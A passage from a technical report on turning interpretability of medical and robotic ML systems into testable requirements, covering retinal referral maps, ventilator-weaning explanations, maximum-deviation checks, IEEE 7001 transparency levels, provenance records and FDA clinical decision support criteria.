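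But a clinician wants to know whether to believe the referral, and meeting the definition does not establish that. Nobody can see why the segmentation network labelled a region as fluid, and its map of the eye may be wrong. With the unfamiliar scanner, the network mislabelled changes in the picture as additional layers of the retina. The maps still showed exactly what the system had passed to its classifiers, but nearly half the referrals were wrong.

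The classification network is opaque too. A clinician who sees a correct map beside a wrong referral can't tell how the network got from one to the other. The network also learned from maps that the segmentation network produced, including the mistakes in them. If the segmentation network tends to make a particular mistake in eyes with a particular disease, the classification network could learn to use that mistake as a sign of the disease. A clinician looking at the map would see only an error.

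A smaller discrepancy is that the map on the screen differs from what the classifier uses. The classifier gets a reduced copy with about 15% as many points, and the referral is an average over five maps, whereas the viewer shows the map from one selected segmentation network at a time. These differences may not matter in practice, but whether they do should be tested.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the map lets clinicians understand decisions. Ward and Habli offer the map and the system's structure as evidence. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that the viewer may let clinicians discard a referral when the system has obviously failed, for example when a poor image has produced a faulty map. They illustrate this with videos but did not measure it. The eight experts in their study read scans without seeing the system's maps or referrals, so the results show how well the experts and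 the system each performed alone, not whether a person with the map would catch the system's mistakes. The study also left out scans with severe image faults, which a clinic would normally repeat.

### Acceptance criteria for the map

The hazard is that a clinician accepts a referral that is not urgent enough and the patient loses sight while waiting. The map can help prevent this only if it shows the eye correctly, the referral depends on it in a clinically sensible way, and clinicians use it to catch mistakes. Each condition needs its own criterion. The values here are invented, and the sample sizes come from the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence.

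| | The map matches the eye | The referral follows the map | Clinicians catch mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The map shows every sign of disease that determines the referral | Adding or removing such a sign changes the referral as a specialist would expect | Clinicians reject a referral that is not urgent enough |
| Threshold | 95% of scans | 95% of edits | 80% of clinicians |
| Test | Specialists mark 59 scans without seeing the maps, and the maps miss nothing | A specialist edits the maps of 59 patients, and every referral changes as expected | 14 clinicians review 20 cases each, with one wrong referral among them, and all 14 reject it |
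| Conditions | A separate test for each type of scanner | The same edit in all five maps | Normal clinic time per case, and no warning that a mistake is present |

The test in the middle column is possible only because the maps are the classifier's only input. An engineer can erase a pocket of fluid from the maps, run the classification network again and see whether the referral changes. If the network predicted the referral directly from the scan, the engineer would have to edit the scan itself to show a realistic healthy retina.

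The test with clinicians needs a limit on false alarms, because anyone could catch the mistake by rejecting every referral. If a clinician fails by rejecting more than two of the 19 correct referrals, someone who rejects three cases at random has only a 15% chance of passing. Some of the cases could come from the 55 wrong referrals in the original study, provided enough of those were less urgent than they should have been.

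Passing would still not prove that the map helped, since a good clinician may spot the mistake from the scan alone. A second group of 14 should therefore review the same cases without the map. If the group with the map misses nothing, the other group has to miss at least four for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Detecting a smaller benefit would require a larger trial.

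### Explanations as evidence for developers

Ward and Habli expect a safety argument to grow with the project, and the audience for explanations changes along the way. While a team prepares data, explanations may expose gaps in it. During training they can guide the design, and during verification they can reveal weaknesses in the finished model. Clinicians need explanations of individual decisions only once the system is in use.

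Jia and colleagues, including Habli, work at the verification stage. Their model advises on weaning, which means taking a patient in intensive care off a mechanical ventilator. If staff remove the breathing tube too soon, the patient may be unable to breathe alone, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's exposure to the complications of ventilation.

The ventilator-weaning study used MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. It compared the performance of different machine-learning models and then applied post-hoc methods to find out what a model had learned. Here the explanations are evidence for the safety case. Developers and the clinicians who advise them read the explanations, but doctors at the bedside don't need to see them.

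One form of evidence is a ranking of the inputs by how much they affect the predictions, which clinicians can compare with what they know about weaning. If a patient's age dominates and the breathing measurements have little effect, the developers have reason to investigate, even if the model scored well on its test data.

Jia and colleagues also discuss influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training data. Developers could find out how much one patient's record matters by deleting it and training the model again, but doing this for thousands of records would take too long. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Let *L* be the model's error on a record, *n* the number of training records, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error with respect to the model's parameters. Deleting training record *z* changes the error on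 a new patient *t* by approximately

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how record *z* influenced the parameters during training. Multiplying it by *H*⁻¹/*n* estimates how the parameters would change if *z* were removed from the training data, and multiplying by ∇*L*(*t*) converts that into a change in error for the new patient. The result is positive if *z* helped with this prediction and negative if it did harm. If the records that most harmed a wrong prediction all have the wrong time for removing the tube, the developers know which data to repair. The formula is an approximation, and its derivation assumes a smoother training problem than that of a neural network, so the developers should check it by deleting a few influential records and retraining.

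The York pattern helps show how the weaning case differs from the retinal one. The weaning explanations are for a development team before deployment, so the claims about time and setting are easy to support. The claim about fidelity is harder to support because the explanations are post-hoc and nothing guarantees that they are faithful, so the team has to measure their fidelity.

Agreement with clinical knowledge is also weaker evidence than it looks, and a ranking of a model's inputs can show that the model is bad more convincingly than it can show that it is good. Staff often reduce a patient's sedation because they already plan to remove the tube. A model trained on hospital records could learn to detect that plan, and low sedation would then rank high among its inputs. A clinician would find the ranking sensible, but the model would be repeating the staff's decision instead of assessing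 whether the patient was ready.

### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations

Rudin would ask why a hospital should use an opaque model for such a decision at all. Her central argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be entirely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and the hospital could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and the user cannot easily tell which patients those are.

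*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger as a gap between the explanation and the model. For an unusual patient, the explanation may suggest no problem while the model produces a disastrous output. Testing is likely to miss such a patient because unusual cases are also rare in test data.

Rudin also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Often many models fit the same data about equally well, and she expects some of them to be simple enough to understand.

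Rudin and her critics, McDermid and colleagues, can both be right about accuracy, but for different tasks. A buyer could therefore, for example, require the supplier of an opaque model to train a transparent one on the same data, report the error rates of both, and justify using the opaque model by the harm that its greater accuracy prevents. If the two perform equally well, there is little reason to choose the opaque model.

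Jia and colleagues' warning about simple models with many inputs applies here too, since a weaning model with dozens of measurements could be hard to understand even if its form is simple. Rudin's recommendation therefore needs an acceptance criterion, such as clinicians being able to predict the model's output for a new patient, as much as a post-hoc method does.

The retinal system fits each side only partly. Its inputs are millions of light-intensity values, and nobody has a short decision tree for such data. The designers made the step between the two networks readable but left both networks opaque. The equal error rates support Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, although she would not call this system transparent.

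Transparency also doesn't make a model correct. Readable rules make a fault easier to find, but someone still has to look for it.

### How far a model can stray from a trusted one

Wei and colleagues propose a way to automate part of that search. An engineer takes a new model *f* and a reference model *f*₀ that people already trust, and finds the input for which the two disagree most. The size of the disagreement is the maximum deviation:

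max *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)), over all *x* in *C*

*D* measures the difference between two outputs, such as the gap between two predicted probabilities. *C* is the certification set, which should contain every input that the model might receive, however unlikely. A body temperature of 27°C belongs in it because a patient could have severe hypothermia. If the developers trained the model only on men, they can include women to see how badly it might behave on their data.

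The reference can be an established medical risk score, a simple model that experts have checked, or a product that a regulator has approved. Wei and colleagues mention the American rule that lets the maker of an updated medical device show "substantial equivalence" to an approved one. A small maximum deviation from the approved version would support that claim.

The calculation is exact for decision trees. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs and gives one output for the whole region. The engineer pairs every leaf of the new tree with every leaf of the reference tree, discards the pairs whose regions do not overlap, and compares the outputs within each remaining pair.

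Suppose the ward alarm uses a decision tree to estimate the probability that a patient is deteriorating, and a supplier offers a new tree to replace it. In the table, which uses invented figures, each row is a leaf of the old tree, each column is a leaf of the new one, and each cell gives the difference between the two leaves' probabilities.

| | New: over 30 breaths a minute (0.9) | New: up to 30 breaths, oxygen below 85% (0.9) | New: all others (0.1) |
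|---|---|---|---|
| Old: oxygen below 90% (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Old: oxygen 90% or more, over 25 breaths (0.8) | 0.1 | no overlap | 0.7 |
| Old: all others (0.1) | no overlap | no overlap | 0 |

Six comparisons cover every possible patient. The maximum deviation, 0.8, occurs when oxygen is at least 85% but below 90% and the patient takes no more than 30 breaths a minute. The new tree would not raise an alarm for these patients, and a test set of a hundred patients might include none of them.

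An additive model is nearly as easy to search. It gives each input a score that depends on that input alone, adds the scores, and may convert the total to a probability. If the inputs can vary independently, the highest total is the sum of the highest scores, so the engineer can search one input at a time. With forty inputs and ten possible values for each, this takes 400 evaluations, while searching all the combinations would take 10⁴⁰. When the reference is a tree, the engineer repeats the search for the highest and lowest totals within each leaf.

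For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, Wei and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the largest disagreement between the two models, and these bounds tighten as the search continues. For a neural network, they have only general methods that query the model at selected points and may miss the point where the disagreement is largest. They prove a better guarantee for such a search when both models are interpretable, by which they mean that each model divides the inputs into a few regions where its output changes smoothly. This advantage disappears if either model is a black box. A hospital that compares a neural network for weaning with a simple, trusted score therefore cannot be sure it has found the largest disagreement.

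This gives transparent models a measurable safety advantage that does not depend on whether anyone feels they understand the model. The advantage comes from the model's structure, not directly from its readability. A tree with 3,000 leaves is too large for a person to read in practice, but comparing it with the three-leaf alarm takes at most 9,000 steps.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on mortgage and income data, where no lives are at risk. The search automatically found a strange dip in an additive model of income for people who reported capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. In the mortgage data, the reference tree gave applicants a low chance of approval if their debt payments exceeded 52% of income. A new additive model raised some of these applicants' chances because they had asked for preapproval, and here an expert might prefer the tree's prediction. The tree gave another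 group of applicants the same 65% chance of approval, while the new model distinguished between them in a way that an expert might prefer.

A large deviation can be an improvement, so Wei and colleagues don't want deviation used as just another score for choosing models. A requirement such as "the deviation shall not exceed 0.2" could force a supplier to copy the old model's faults. A better requirement would be that a clinician review every region where the deviation exceeds 0.2 and record which model is right and why.

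The method also cannot find mistakes that the two models share. Both trees in the example give a probability of 0.1 for a patient on an oxygen mask with a normal oxygen reading and 24 breaths a minute, so the deviation is zero and neither tree raises an alarm.

### Later safety cases

Ward and Habli wanted machine-learning practitioners to try their pattern and to connect safety properties more concretely with interpretability needs. An engineer could use the pattern to fill the interpretability branch left open by the AMLAS guidance, which Habli co-wrote a year later. The guidance would then add a required link to a safety outcome, which the pattern lacks.

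Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, make explainability a goal in its own right. They extend structured arguments from safety to aims such as fairness, accountability and explainability, and want the people a system affects to take part. This widens the audience beyond the clinicians and developers in the York examples. But such an argument doesn't test whether an explanation prevents harm, so a safety assessor can't simply transfer it into a safety case.

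In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider generative models, whose developers discover many of their abilities only after training. They point out that nobody can explain the internal workings of large neural networks in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding each component cannot be fully applied. In their scheme, evidence about a model's mechanism is one of seven kinds of evidence, which also include test results, expert judgement and records from real use. Many of the arguments become comparative, for example that a system is no worse than the one it replaces.

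They also stress that a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the organisation that uses it. Nothing in the York pattern prompts a review after such an update, and the retinal system shows why one is needed. When the scanner changed, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6%, even though every entry in the argument (the two networks, the clinicians and the map beside each prediction) stayed the same. A safety case that uses the pattern should therefore list the changes that invalidate its evidence, such as a new scanner, a retrained network or a different group of users, and the tests that the team must then repeat.

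## Transparency levels and stored records: requirements checked by inspection

Repeating tests after every change is expensive. For the retinal system, the hospital would have to bring back its specialists and clinicians whenever the supplier retrained a network. Inspection costs far less. One person with a checklist can find out in an afternoon whether a system has a manual and a data log, without calculating a sample size. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a standard that sets out transparency requirements that can be checked by inspection. Vonderhaar and colleagues have similarly tried to break interpretability down into a list of records to keep.

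### Five audiences, each with its own scale

IEEE (2022) published its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, a little over five years after approving the project. The abstract in Standard.no's *IEEE 7001* includes safety-critical systems in the standard's scope and lists care robots, automated vehicles and medical diagnosis systems as examples of what it covers. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven other documents, including the European Union's AI Act, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*. Almost all contained transparency requirements, but these differed on what information to provide and to whom, and many were vague.

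Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft of the standard, which distinguishes five audiences:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can begin to predict it.
- Bystanders and the wider public need to recognise that they are dealing with a machine and to know what data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the makers verified and validated the system.
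- Accident investigators need details of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings and to know how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system probably already has, while in 2021 engineers could not readily build systems that met some of the higher levels. The table paraphrases the draft levels for robots, which the published standard may word differently.

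| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the last action | As level 2, but the log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
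| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, with tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators build on each other, but a robot can meet a higher level for users without meeting the lower ones. For example, a robot at level 4 for users may have no manual.

An assessor awards a level if the property it describes is demonstrably present. The draft's definition of transparency would justify a much stricter check, since it requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form that is meaningful to its audience. A strict assessor could use this definition to insist that real users try out the manual, but a manual can pass the check for presence without any user having opened it.

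The draft also sets a low threshold for compliance. A system needs to reach only level 1 for a single audience, so the neural-network ward alarm would comply as soon as the supplier shipped it with a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want its maker to report the levels for every audience. A buyer should likewise specify the level for each audience in the contract, because "the alarm shall comply with IEEE 7001" is hardly more useful than "the alarm shall be interpretable".

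### A toy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

An assessor can use the levels to grade an existing system, and a manufacturer can use them to set targets for one it has not yet built. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the first use with RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear with face recognition and a chatbot. They illustrate the second with nextVac, a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to design one for hospitals and care homes.

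| Audience | RoboTED (assessment) | Hospital vacuum cleaner (specification) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Levels 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an interactive online guide | Levels 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public | Level 1: the bear announces that it is a robot | Levels 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what the robot is doing, and public information explains what data it stores |
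| Certifiers | Level 2: a toy-safety certificate and descriptions of the system and its validation | Level 3: certification, similar descriptions and a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | Level 2: a data log | Level 3: a data log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | Level 2: an ethical risk assessment | Level 4: quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails |

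The bear has a data log because an earlier risk assessment found that investigating an accident would be nearly impossible without one. That assessment also identified the risks that a child might come to believe the bear cares for them and that parents might trust it too much. An inspector can confirm that the manual explains these risks. But the transparency assessment doesn't cover how the chatbot chooses its replies, which is probably where much of the deception would come from.

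The vacuum cleaner's specification also gives reasons for leaving levels out, and other specifications could usefully do the same. Users get no "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours, which it indicates with lights and sounds. The log omits the reasons for decisions because the behaviours are few and the robot does not learn. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer of a robot that does learn would need either to provide level 4 for investigators or to give a different reason for leaving it out.

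Level 4 is harder to judge by inspection than it looks. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple event recorders in driverless cars for showing what went wrong but not why, and logging reasons is meant to fix that. If engineers wrote the robot's decision rules by hand, the log can name the rule that applied. A neural network has no such rule, so its designers would have to log something like a post-hoc explanation. An inspector can confirm that the log contains an explanation, but not that it accurately reflects how the network reached its decision.

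There seem to be few published assessments of real products against the standard. The user functions also remain difficult to build. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems that explain themselves, proposes a separate scale of six levels. At level 1, people can retrieve an explanation while the system is running. At level 2, the system detects on its own that its behaviour needs explaining. For the higher levels, the review found only conceptual work, some of it with partial prototypes.

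### How a data log performed in a staged accident

Level 3 for investigators calls for a log that follows an existing standard, but in 2021 there was no such standard for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of one. Its "ethical black box" is a flight recorder for robots that interact with people.

The draft lists the fields that each record may contain, and most are optional. Records of the robot's operation must include the time and some housekeeping data, such as a checksum for detecting corrupted entries. The sensor readings, the motor positions and the robot's "decision code and reason" are all optional. This makes sense for a format that has to suit very different robots, but a log can follow the draft without containing any decisions.

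When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest record. A recorder that can store 400 records and writes one every second therefore holds only the last six minutes and 40 seconds. If the robot keeps running for ten minutes after it knocks someone over, the recorder will have overwritten the records of the accident, even though an inspector would have found a working recorder and records in the right format.

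In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried out such a recorder on a staged accident. They don't mention IEEE 7001, but their experiment comes close to testing the standard's requirements for investigators. A volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker who wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. Paul scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on working alone until a box drops on his face. Two other volunteers, who did not know the plot, investigated by interviewing the witnesses and reading the log.

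The recorder was designed to save twelve values every second. Six covered the muscle sensors and the decisions that started the elbow motors, and the other six covered the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. When the recorder was used, a minor fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. Inspecting the design a week earlier would not have revealed the problem, because the design included all twelve values.

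The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not used the exoskeleton to push Mike, but the investigators could not be confident of this without the missing muscle data. When the box fell, every value in the log dropped to zero, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power.

But a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry which confirms that the robot is on and working. The two investigators, who had no expertise in exoskeletons, also found the log's twelve columns of numbers hard to interpret. They needed a tool that would plot the values over time or play them back, but IEEE 7001's draft includes such tools only at level 5 for investigators, the top of the scale.

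The experiment staged one accident with a simple cause, so it can't show how often such logs succeed. But it exposed three weaknesses (the missing data, the ambiguous zeros and the unreadable format) that a checklist would probably have missed.

### From "interpretable" to "shall save the training dataset"

Vonderhaar and colleagues want records of a model's development instead of its operation. These records, called provenance, show where the data and model came from and how people changed them. They can include who labelled the data and when, which examples the team excluded, how it split the data for training and testing, and which software versions it used.

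Their method starts with a general requirement and breaks it down until each piece is something an engineer can check. For a linear regression, a model that fits a straight line to data, the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. The development pipeline shall provide the user with interpretations of predictions.
2. The products of development, such as datasets and model versions, shall be traceable throughout the model's life.
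3. The pipeline shall save provenance to make this possible.
4. The pipeline shall save the training dataset.
5. The pipeline shall save the testing dataset.
6. The pipeline shall save the preprocessing steps, which are the changes made to the data before training.
7. The pipeline shall save the regression function.

An inspector can check the last four requirements by opening a file. Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that verifying them also verifies the provenance requirement above them and, through it, the interpretability requirement at the top.

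The first requirement in the chain is that the user gets an interpretation, but the last four only require the supplier to archive records. A supplier could meet all four without showing the user anything, so meeting them does not establish that the first is met. Closing this gap would take an added requirement that the user receive an interpretation, and a test of whether the user understands it.

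### Rebuilding a line in a spreadsheet

The first demonstration tests whether the saved records are enough to reconstruct the model. Vonderhaar and colleagues saved the provenance of a simple published example of linear regression, then followed the record in Microsoft Excel. They removed the empty data points, standardised the input, calculated the line of best fit, and got the same function as the original code.

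Standardising means subtracting the average from each input and dividing by the standard deviation, and a small example with invented figures shows why this step has to be in the record. Suppose the inputs have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 29, and the model is

*y* = 50 + 29*z*, where *z* = (*x* − 50) / 29

An input of 79 gives *z* = 1 and a prediction of 79. An investigator who had the function but not the preprocessing step might enter 79 for *z* and get 2,341.

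The rebuild provides better evidence about the archive than inspection does, because it would have failed if an essential record had been missing or wrong. It is weaker evidence of interpretability, since the model has only two parameters and can be understood with school algebra anyway. With a complete enough record, an engineer might also reproduce a neural network with millions of parameters exactly, without anyone understanding how it works.

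Even with this simple model, the tool for saving the records had no proper place for preprocessing steps, so the team had to store them as model parameters, which they acknowledge is incorrect. They found no available tool that tracked everything correctly and plan to build one. An inspector might well pass this record because it contains the steps, even though an investigator who looked under preprocessing would not find them.

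### Counterfactuals for a classifier

The second demonstration uses a binary classifier that takes details such as age, education and weekly working hours and predicts whether a person has a high income. People can't work through this model by hand, so Vonderhaar and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations. They suggest using these to map which combinations of inputs lead to a prediction of high income, and illustrate the idea with a sphere that has the high incomes inside and the others outside.

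A real classifier's boundary may be much less regular than a sphere, and a set of counterfactuals marks only some points near it. Such a set could miss a narrow feature like the dip that Wei and colleagues found in their income model.

The requirements for this demonstration call for the datasets, the preprocessing steps, the selected features and the counterfactuals, but not for the trained classifier itself. A supplier could therefore meet them with an archive that gives an investigator no way to find out what the classifier would do for a new person. Retraining might not help, because training often involves random choices and can produce a slightly different model each time.

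No one tested whether users understood either model, and neither example is safety-critical. Vonderhaar and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the available interpretability methods. They left out surrogate models, which are simple models that methods such as LIME fit to a complex one, because they considered these to be interpretable models used in a different way. That difference is important for safety because an engineer could rebuild a surrogate perfectly from the record even though it misdescribes the complex model.

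Their unusual distinction between interpretability (of the data) and explainability (of the model) narrows the result further, because they leave the verification of explainability to future work. Counterfactuals seem to count as explainability, since they describe how a model responds to its inputs. A nurse who asks why the alarm stayed silent is also asking about the model, so her requirement is one of explainability too, which they do not yet claim the method can verify.

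### An alarm that passes every item

Suppose the supplier of the neural-network ward alarm sets out to satisfy both checklists, and an inspector ticks every item. Nurses get a manual and a simulation in which they can move sliders for oxygen, breathing rate and pulse and see how the alarm responds. The log holds every input and every decision, with a reason for each decision, such as "score 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50". The archive contains the datasets, the preprocessing steps, the selected features, the counterfactuals and also the trained network.

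The alarm still stays silent for deteriorating patients whose oxygen masks keep their readings normal, because the network has no input for extra oxygen. The simulation has no slider for a mask, so the nurses can't discover this by using it. The logged reason is correct for every night the alarm stays silent, but it doesn't help predict the next such night.

A forward simulation would reveal the problem. A tester shows a nurse the records of 20 patients who were deteriorating, five of whom were on masks, and asks whether the alarm sounded for each one. Everything she has read suggests that the alarm detects deterioration, so she answers yes each time. She is right about 15 patients (75%) and wrong about the five on masks, whom the alarm missed.

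In their 2021 paper, Winfield and colleagues raise much the same doubt about their standard. They ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand the behaviour that emerges from them, as may happen with a deep neural network. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people over-confident in a model. They answer that an assessment is still worth making, especially if it exposes gaps in transparency. This defence is fair when the supplier has left something out, but the ward alarm's assessment has no such gap.

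### When a record is the right requirement

Some evidence is lost if nobody saves it. For example, after a patient dies, the hospital can't recreate the measurements that the alarm received. An investigator needs a record of them, so it makes sense to require that record directly.

Records also support the other methods in a safety case. Developers need the training data and final parameters to calculate which training examples influenced a wrong prediction, and they need the previous model to find where an updated one differs most from it. If the supplier replaces the model, a record of the version shows the hospital which of its test results no longer apply. A clinician who read the ward alarm's archived list of inputs might even have found the fault by noticing that none of them concerned extra oxygen, although the requirement to save the list doesn't require anyone to read it.

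A record requirement should therefore include a use for the record. For the ward alarm, with invented values, it could read:

> For any decision in the past 90 days, the hospital shall be able to reproduce the logged score to within 0.01 by running the stored version of the model on the stored inputs.

To check this, the hospital picks 299 decisions at random, each from a different patient, and replays them. If every score matches, the hospital can conclude from the zero-failure rule, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 99%. The replay would catch missing inputs, a mislabelled model version and a lost preprocessing step, which a checklist can miss. Gaps in the log need a separate check, because nobody can replay a decision that the system never recorded. A heartbeat entry every minute would show whether the alarm and its recorder were running.

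The 90-day retention period also needs a justification. Winfield and colleagues point out that transparency can conflict with privacy, and they specified that nextVac's log would hold no personal data. A hospital's log can't exclude personal data, because the inputs to its alarm are patients' measurements. The hospital could check how long staff and families have taken to report past incidents, and keep the records for longer than nearly all of those delays.

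## Clinical decision support: when the law asks that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation

US federal law contains an interpretability requirement for some medical software. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients often counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, provided that a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Software that qualifies is not subject to the FDA's device rules, so makers have a commercial reason to make their software reviewable.

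### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 360j(o) of title 21 of the US Code, which the government publishes on govinfo. It covers software whose maker intends it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline;
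3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, the intent being that they do not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

The software has to meet all four criteria. The first depends only on the software's input, so no explanation can make up for failing it. The Moorfields retinal system analyses medical scans, so it would be a device even if every tissue map were perfect and both its networks were transparent. A program that works from a radiologist's written report could still qualify for the exemption. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* reports that radiology accounts for 76% of the more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised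 by April 2026. Most of these presumably analyse images and could not use the exemption.

The line between a measurement and a pattern is less obvious. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's guidance on how it reads the criteria, classifies a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

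The guidance also describes software very close to the ward alarm. It analyses hourly readings of blood oxygen and heart rate for signs that a patient is deteriorating, and alerts staff. The FDA considers that it fails all four criteria. The three-rule decision tree would therefore almost certainly be a device too, although a nurse can work through it in seconds. Interpretability helps software qualify for the exemption mainly when it supports slower decisions, and choosing a transparent model would not help an alarm qualify.

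### The binding statute and the non-binding guidance

Only the statute is legally binding. The FDA states that its guidance creates no legally enforceable duties and that the word "should" in it means a recommendation. A manufacturer may use another approach if it allows the review described in the statute.

| | Statute (binding) | Guidance (the FDA's reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the basis | The maker must intend the software to enable it | Lists four kinds of information to supply |
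| Urgent decisions | Not mentioned in the four criteria | Software for them fails the fourth criterion |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | A reason to doubt that users review urgent recommendations |
| Tests with users | Not mentioned | "In some cases" developers may need them |

Guidance is easier to change than a statute, and the FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026. It did so without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for such changes. The revision removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion, and it added urgency as a topic under the fourth. But the National Law Review found at least one reference that still tied urgency to the third. On 29 January, the FDA replaced the document with a version that deletes a leftover reference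 to time-critical decisions. In August it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the paper sets no new requirements.

The statute lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring exempt software back under device regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary has to publish the evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment, and consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendations.

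### What the clinician should receive

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers supply four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

1. The purpose of the software, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers.
2. The medical information it needs as input, with plain instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
3. A plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general method, the data (so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients) and the results of clinical studies.
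4. With each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

A maker can write the first three once, but the fourth has to appear in the output. None of them requires a transparent model. The FDA wants an adequate description of the basis for a recommendation, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading the reader and suggests starting with the information that matters most for the decision.

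Two of the FDA's example programs compare a patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies and rank the approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program meets the criterion. It provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, gives the basis of the ranking, identifies the studies that most closely match the patient, and shows the warnings from the drugs' labelling. The depression program is a device because it omits the full reports, the closest matches and the warnings.

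Two other examples are software that suggests follow-up care. The first uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, to suggest options such as an office visit or a chest scan. It shows the patient's figures beside those of similar patients and points out days with no step data. It meets the criterion. The second suggests what to do after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device because clinicians can't tell which parts of the record it considers, whether the developers validated it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

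In all four examples, the FDA decides by looking at what information the clinician gets. This is inspection, and it has the same weakness as the transparency levels, because a doctor may never open the study reports.

### Urgent decisions and automation

The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. This bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (errors of omission). The danger with the ward alarm is an error of omission, since a nurse may not check a patient with an oxygen mask while the alarm is silent.

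The guidance does not specify how much time is enough. In one example, software predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The agency will enforce them if the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Makers have to judge for themselves how the rules apply to predictions over periods between a day and several years.

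One test is to measure how long doctors take to review a recommendation. If the slowest tenth need more than eight minutes and the clinic allows five, the software fails because these doctors don't have enough time for review, regardless of how the decision is classified.

### Turning the criterion into tests

The step-counting software is a convenient example because the hazard is easy to see. A patient whose lungs are getting worse may leave the step counter at home on bad days. The average then comes only from good days, the software suggests waiting, and the physician agrees. With invented values, the template gives:

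> When the software lists follow-up options, it shall show the physician, on a single screen, the step counts it used, the days without data and the figures for similar patients. The display shall enable at least 90% of physicians to name a flaw planted in the data within three minutes of viewing the screen, under normal clinic conditions.

Evaluators need to check separately whether the basis of a recommendation is provided, whether physicians can review it, and whether they do so without being reminded.

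| | The information is present | Physicians can review it | Physicians do review it |
|---|---|---|---|
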